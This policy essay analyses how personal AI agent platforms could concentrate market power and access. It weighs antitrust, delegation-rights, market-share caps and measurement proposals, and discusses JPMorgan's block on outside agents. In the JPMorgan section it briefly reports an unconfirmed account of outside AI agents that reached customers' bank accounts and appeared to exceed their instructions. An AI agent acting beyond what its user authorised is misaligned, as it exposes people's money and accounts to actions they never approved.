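In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on consumers' personal agents. George Colville (2026), who works on the subject there, summarizes its argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. He expects AI companies to compete to supply the one assistant through which people shop, read news, book travel and deal with government. The winner could charge merchants high commissions, favor advertisers, or use people's data to charge each person the most they would pay. It could also threaten to cut off essential services for political ends.

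Large technology companies start with an advantage because their assistants can draw on products people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft, and shows which ones share data with the company's assistant or steer people toward the company's other services.

The Open Markets Institute wants governments to treat dominant AI agents more like other gatekeepers. Its European branch has asked the European Commission to bring them under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and to put stronger duties on cloud companies. In the institute's response to the Commission's review of the DMA, the branch's director, Max von Thun, says the law will work only if the Commission regularly updates it for new technologies. Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, also from the institute, proposes a simpler rule that would require an agent either to work for its user or to make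 clear that it works for a company.

Providers would lose income from commissions and favored placement, and might charge users more to make up for it. Regulators would need to prove that a company dominates a market whose products change every few months. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that the DMA assumes digital markets are built around entrenched Big Tech companies, and could soon be out of date as AI changes how people reach businesses. On this view, regulators might protect customers from an established gatekeeper while a new one grows. By contrast, the think tank Bruegel (2026) says past enforcement showed that preventing market power in AI services is far better than trying to remove it later.

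Menlo Ventures' estimate that OpenAI's share of business spending fell by almost half in two years gives ICLE's position some support. But the estimate covers models, which customers can replace more easily than an agent that has access to 20 accounts and years of personal history. Early action therefore makes more sense for agent platforms than for models. Even then, gatekeeper rules would mainly stop a provider from favoring itself, and would not make it a less attractive target for thieves.

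### Agents that answer to their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want to prevent this concentration by changing who controls agents. They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", which companies such as Google, Meta or OpenAI control and design to serve their own interests. They propose "agent advocates" that would represent only the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

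An AI agent acting as its user's advocate could read a social media feed and show the user the useful parts without tracking or advertisements. Two people whose advocates deal with each other directly would depend less on a company in the middle. Access tokens could also stay on users' own machines instead of in a shared vault.

The plan needs several things that don't yet exist at the necessary scale:

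- Governments would fund open models and computing power, so that an advocate's developer didn't depend on the companies it was trying to displace.
- Regulators would stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and might require them to provide a technical connection for authorized ones.
- Agents would carry credentials identifying what they are, what they can do and who answers for them.
- Clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and help users who had been cheated.

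Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet often failed. A company that builds loyal agents could also change its business model once it has enough users.

If billions of transactions had to pass through a few clearinghouses, those clearinghouses would be chokepoints even if they did only one thing. SWIFT has one main function, and governments have still used it to watch banks and cut them off. The paper understates this difficulty. It argues that clearinghouses are unlikely to become new platforms because each would have only one function, while platforms combine many. Having several competing clearinghouses, with a right to move between them, would reduce the danger.

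### Rights and duties for agent companies

#### A certified right to delegate

This proposal would require banks, shops and messaging services to admit any agent that a user has authorized and that meets a published safety standard. Zhang and Xu's Delegation Rights model supports such a rule, and the Android decision applies it to five phone features. Lawfare has published a broader argument that the law must secure a place for agents that work for individuals, because markets and social norms have not restrained technology companies.

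Since 2018, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive has let a licensed company start a payment from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. The bank can refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. The customer normally approves each payment, so the license doesn't give the company unlimited use of the account.

Agent companies would pay for certification, and the services required to admit them would pay to build and monitor the connection. The main objection is security. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, says that forced openness conflicts with Europe's own cybersecurity and privacy laws, and describes opening phones to autonomous agents as handing over the keys. It prefers tiered access. Certification partly addresses the security objection, but the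 Android decision lets users waive the requirement for a particular service, and Google warns that scammers will persuade people to do so.

#### Duties that grow with access

A provider's obligations could increase with the authority it holds. An agent platform with 50 small customers might only have to report breaches. At 5,000 customers, it might also need separate encryption keys for each customer, outside audits and a tested way to shut down all its agents' access. At 50,000, regulators might station inspectors at the company. These thresholds are invented, and nobody prominent appears to have proposed scaling AI providers' obligations this way.

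The Payment Services Directive contains a modest precedent. It requires licensed companies that start payments or read account data to carry insurance, and the minimum amount depends partly on the size of their business. Regulators measure size by the value of payments for companies that start them, and by the number of clients for those that only read accounts.

If legal duties increased with a provider's size, the expense would fall mostly on large providers, which can best afford it. But a provider just below a threshold might turn customers away or split into two companies on paper, so regulators would have to count companies under common control as one. Customers might also take the strictest duties as a sign of quality and move to the largest providers, which would increase the concentration.

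### Limits on market structure

#### Caps on a provider's share

A government could bar any one platform from running agents for more than a quarter of the country's banks. This option too has no prominent proponent, at least for AI agents. In the earlier example of a country with 60 banks, each platform could serve at most 15, so the country would need at least four platforms. Once 15 banks had chosen the best platform, the others would have to use a different one.

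India's experience with payment apps suggests that such a cap would be hard to enforce. In November 2020, the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant-payment system, decided that no single app should handle more than 30% of transactions. PhonePe and Google Pay were both over the limit then and still were four years later, when the corporation postponed the deadline to the end of 2026. Enforcing the cap would have meant turning away people who were happy with their app.

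A cap would be easier to introduce before one platform dominates a sector, but regulators would then be guessing which sectors needed it. A cap also replaces the risk of one enormous breach with the risk of smaller, more frequent ones, and it gives little protection if all the platforms rely on the same model or data center.

#### Buying from several suppliers

A firm or government can buy from several suppliers without a law requiring it. DORA mentions a multi-supplier strategy but does not require financial firms to adopt one. A government could require its departments to keep a second supplier ready for their most important work. The main drawbacks are repeated testing and the risk that someone steals tokens from a second store. A department could avoid most of that risk by testing the second supplier's agent on copies of its data and issuing it real tokens only when the first one fails.

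#### Separating agent platforms from model developers

A law could bar a model's developer from running the agents that use it, or from owning the platform that stores customers' access tokens. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using antitrust law to limit companies that combine chips, cloud services, models and products. They also mention a narrower rule barring large platforms from controlling agents in sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare.

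Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called for a technical separation, saying that a company must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *The Insider Problem*). A system outside the model would hold the agent's permissions, so the model could not change them. But Microsoft sells both models and controls, so its version would let one company supply both.

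Ownership rules that separate model developers from agent platforms would go further. An executive at a model developer could no longer both change a model and use customers' tokens through the same company. But developers would lose some of the experience of running agents, which they use to improve their models. The two companies could also blame each other when an agent made a serious mistake. Separation also wouldn't shrink the largest collection of tokens. An independent agent platform with 5,000 customers would hold as many tokens as a platform of the same size owned by OpenAI, and might have less money to protect them.

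### JPMorgan's refusal

On October 13, 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" into customers' accounts because it was too risky for customers and the bank. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials. A month before Dimon's statement, Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that can connect to people's financial accounts.

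JPMorgan still lets an agent see information such as a balance through a connecting service like Plaid, but the agent can't pay a bill or send money. The bank gave no date for allowing more. Brown, citing CNBC, notes that it is also testing its own agent, Smart Cash, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money.

Other financial companies have set different limits on external AI agents. The table combines Hong's and Brown's accounts with 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese report on Wall Street's restrictions.

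| Company | What outside agents can do | What they can't do | The company's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | See some data through a connecting service | Log in as the customer or move money | Smart Cash, in testing |
| Charles Schwab | See balances and investment research, through a planned channel | Log in without authorization or transfer money | Charley |
| Citigroup | Not reported | Log in to accounts or trade on its digital platform | Not reported |
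| Scalable Capital, Germany | Analyze portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades that the user approves | Make payments or withdraw money | Not reported |

JPMorgan has a good security argument, because if millions of people gave their bank passwords to one agent company, a single break-in could expose all their accounts. OAuth was meant to solve the problem of password sharing. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some outside agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this.

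The bank also has a commercial reason to refuse. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the difference is $320 to $490 a year. An agent that moved idle money every night would take away cheap deposits that banks use to make loans. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could cause a new kind of bank run. Wells Fargo chief executive Charlie Scharf called the worry completely exaggerated, since customers can already move their money online in minutes.

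A bank may ban password sharing without a commercial motive. Such a motive becomes more plausible if JPMorgan also refuses an outside agent that uses a limited token, asks the customer to approve each payment and passes the same tests as Smart Cash. The Android decision addresses this problem by requiring Google's own services to meet the conditions Google sets for others. A similar rule would require JPMorgan to publish the standard it applies to Smart Cash and admit any agent that meets it. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which would identify a personal agent to a business and confirm the customer's permission. Poppy could help with this first check, but a correctly identified agent may still make bad payments.

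The same rule would have to cover liability. Dimon said that customers who give an outside agent access must take responsibility for that decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI developers should answer for their products. 财联社 notes that no federal law fully settles how developers, businesses and users would share a loss. JPMorgan has reason to be cautious until a law settles this.

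The large banks' refusal to let outside agents move money limits the accumulation of authority. While it lasts, no AI company can gather payment authority over most of the country's accounts, and each bank's agent can move money only from that bank's customers' accounts. But some of the concentration may move elsewhere. Plaid could end up with read access to accounts at many banks, and the banks' agents could all run on the same developer's model. Customers would also have fewer choices. A certified right to delegate would give them more, but it would also let the most popular certified agent collect authority over accounts at every bank. A bank might then reasonably want to cap how much money one agent company could move in an hour.

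### What a limit would count

A cap or a graduated duty needs a unit of measurement, and the choice of unit affects which provider looks largest. Suppose three platforms each serve 5,000 firms. Platform A has standing access to each firm's bank account, with an average balance of $300,000. Platform B holds only single-invoice permissions, each worth $4,000, and 25,000 of them are valid at any moment. Platform C manages 20 mailboxes per firm and has no access to bank accounts. An action is one kind of operation on one account, such as sending mail. This example assumes three kinds of operation for each bank account and four for each mailbox.

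| Platform | Customers | Valid tokens | Permitted actions | Money within direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: standing access to bank accounts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | $1.5 billion |
| B: single-invoice permissions | 5,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | $100 million |
| C: mailboxes | 5,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | None |

Customers are the easiest to count, and their number roughly indicates how many organizations one breach or shutdown could affect. But a florist and a hospital each count as one customer, and the count can't be used to distinguish among these three platforms.

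Counting tokens would be worse, because it would penalize good security. Platform B has five times as many tokens as Platform A, since it replaced each standing grant with several narrow ones. If a law capped tokens, B could comply by going back to broad permissions.

Counting permitted actions comes closer to measuring what matters, but a regulator would have to weight them, deciding, for example, how many deleted emails equal one payment. Without weights, this measure also ranks Platform A as the smallest. A list of a few serious actions, such as moving money, changing who has access and deleting records, would be easier to apply than a score for everything an agent can do.

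Money at risk ranks the payment platforms correctly. It depends on response time as well as balances. If a thief can move $1 million an hour and the platform takes six hours to notice and revoke access, $6 million is at risk, so a provider could lower its score by reacting faster. But Platform C scores zero, even though someone who controls a firm's mailboxes can reset its passwords and read its contracts. The Payment Services Directive avoids this problem by using different units for different kinds of access. A rule for agents could do the same, measuring payment access in money and access to mailboxes and records by the number of organizations affected.

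The count would also have to come from several sources, because no single institution can see the total. A bank knows what a platform may do with its customers' accounts, and Google knows which mailboxes the platform can read. A supervisor could require the platform to report the total, then check samples against the records of banks and email providers. An inference provider that holds no tokens would still score zero on every measure except customers, although its models may choose the actions of all three platforms' agents. To include such a provider, the supervisor would have to count the actions its models choose, whoever holds the tokens.
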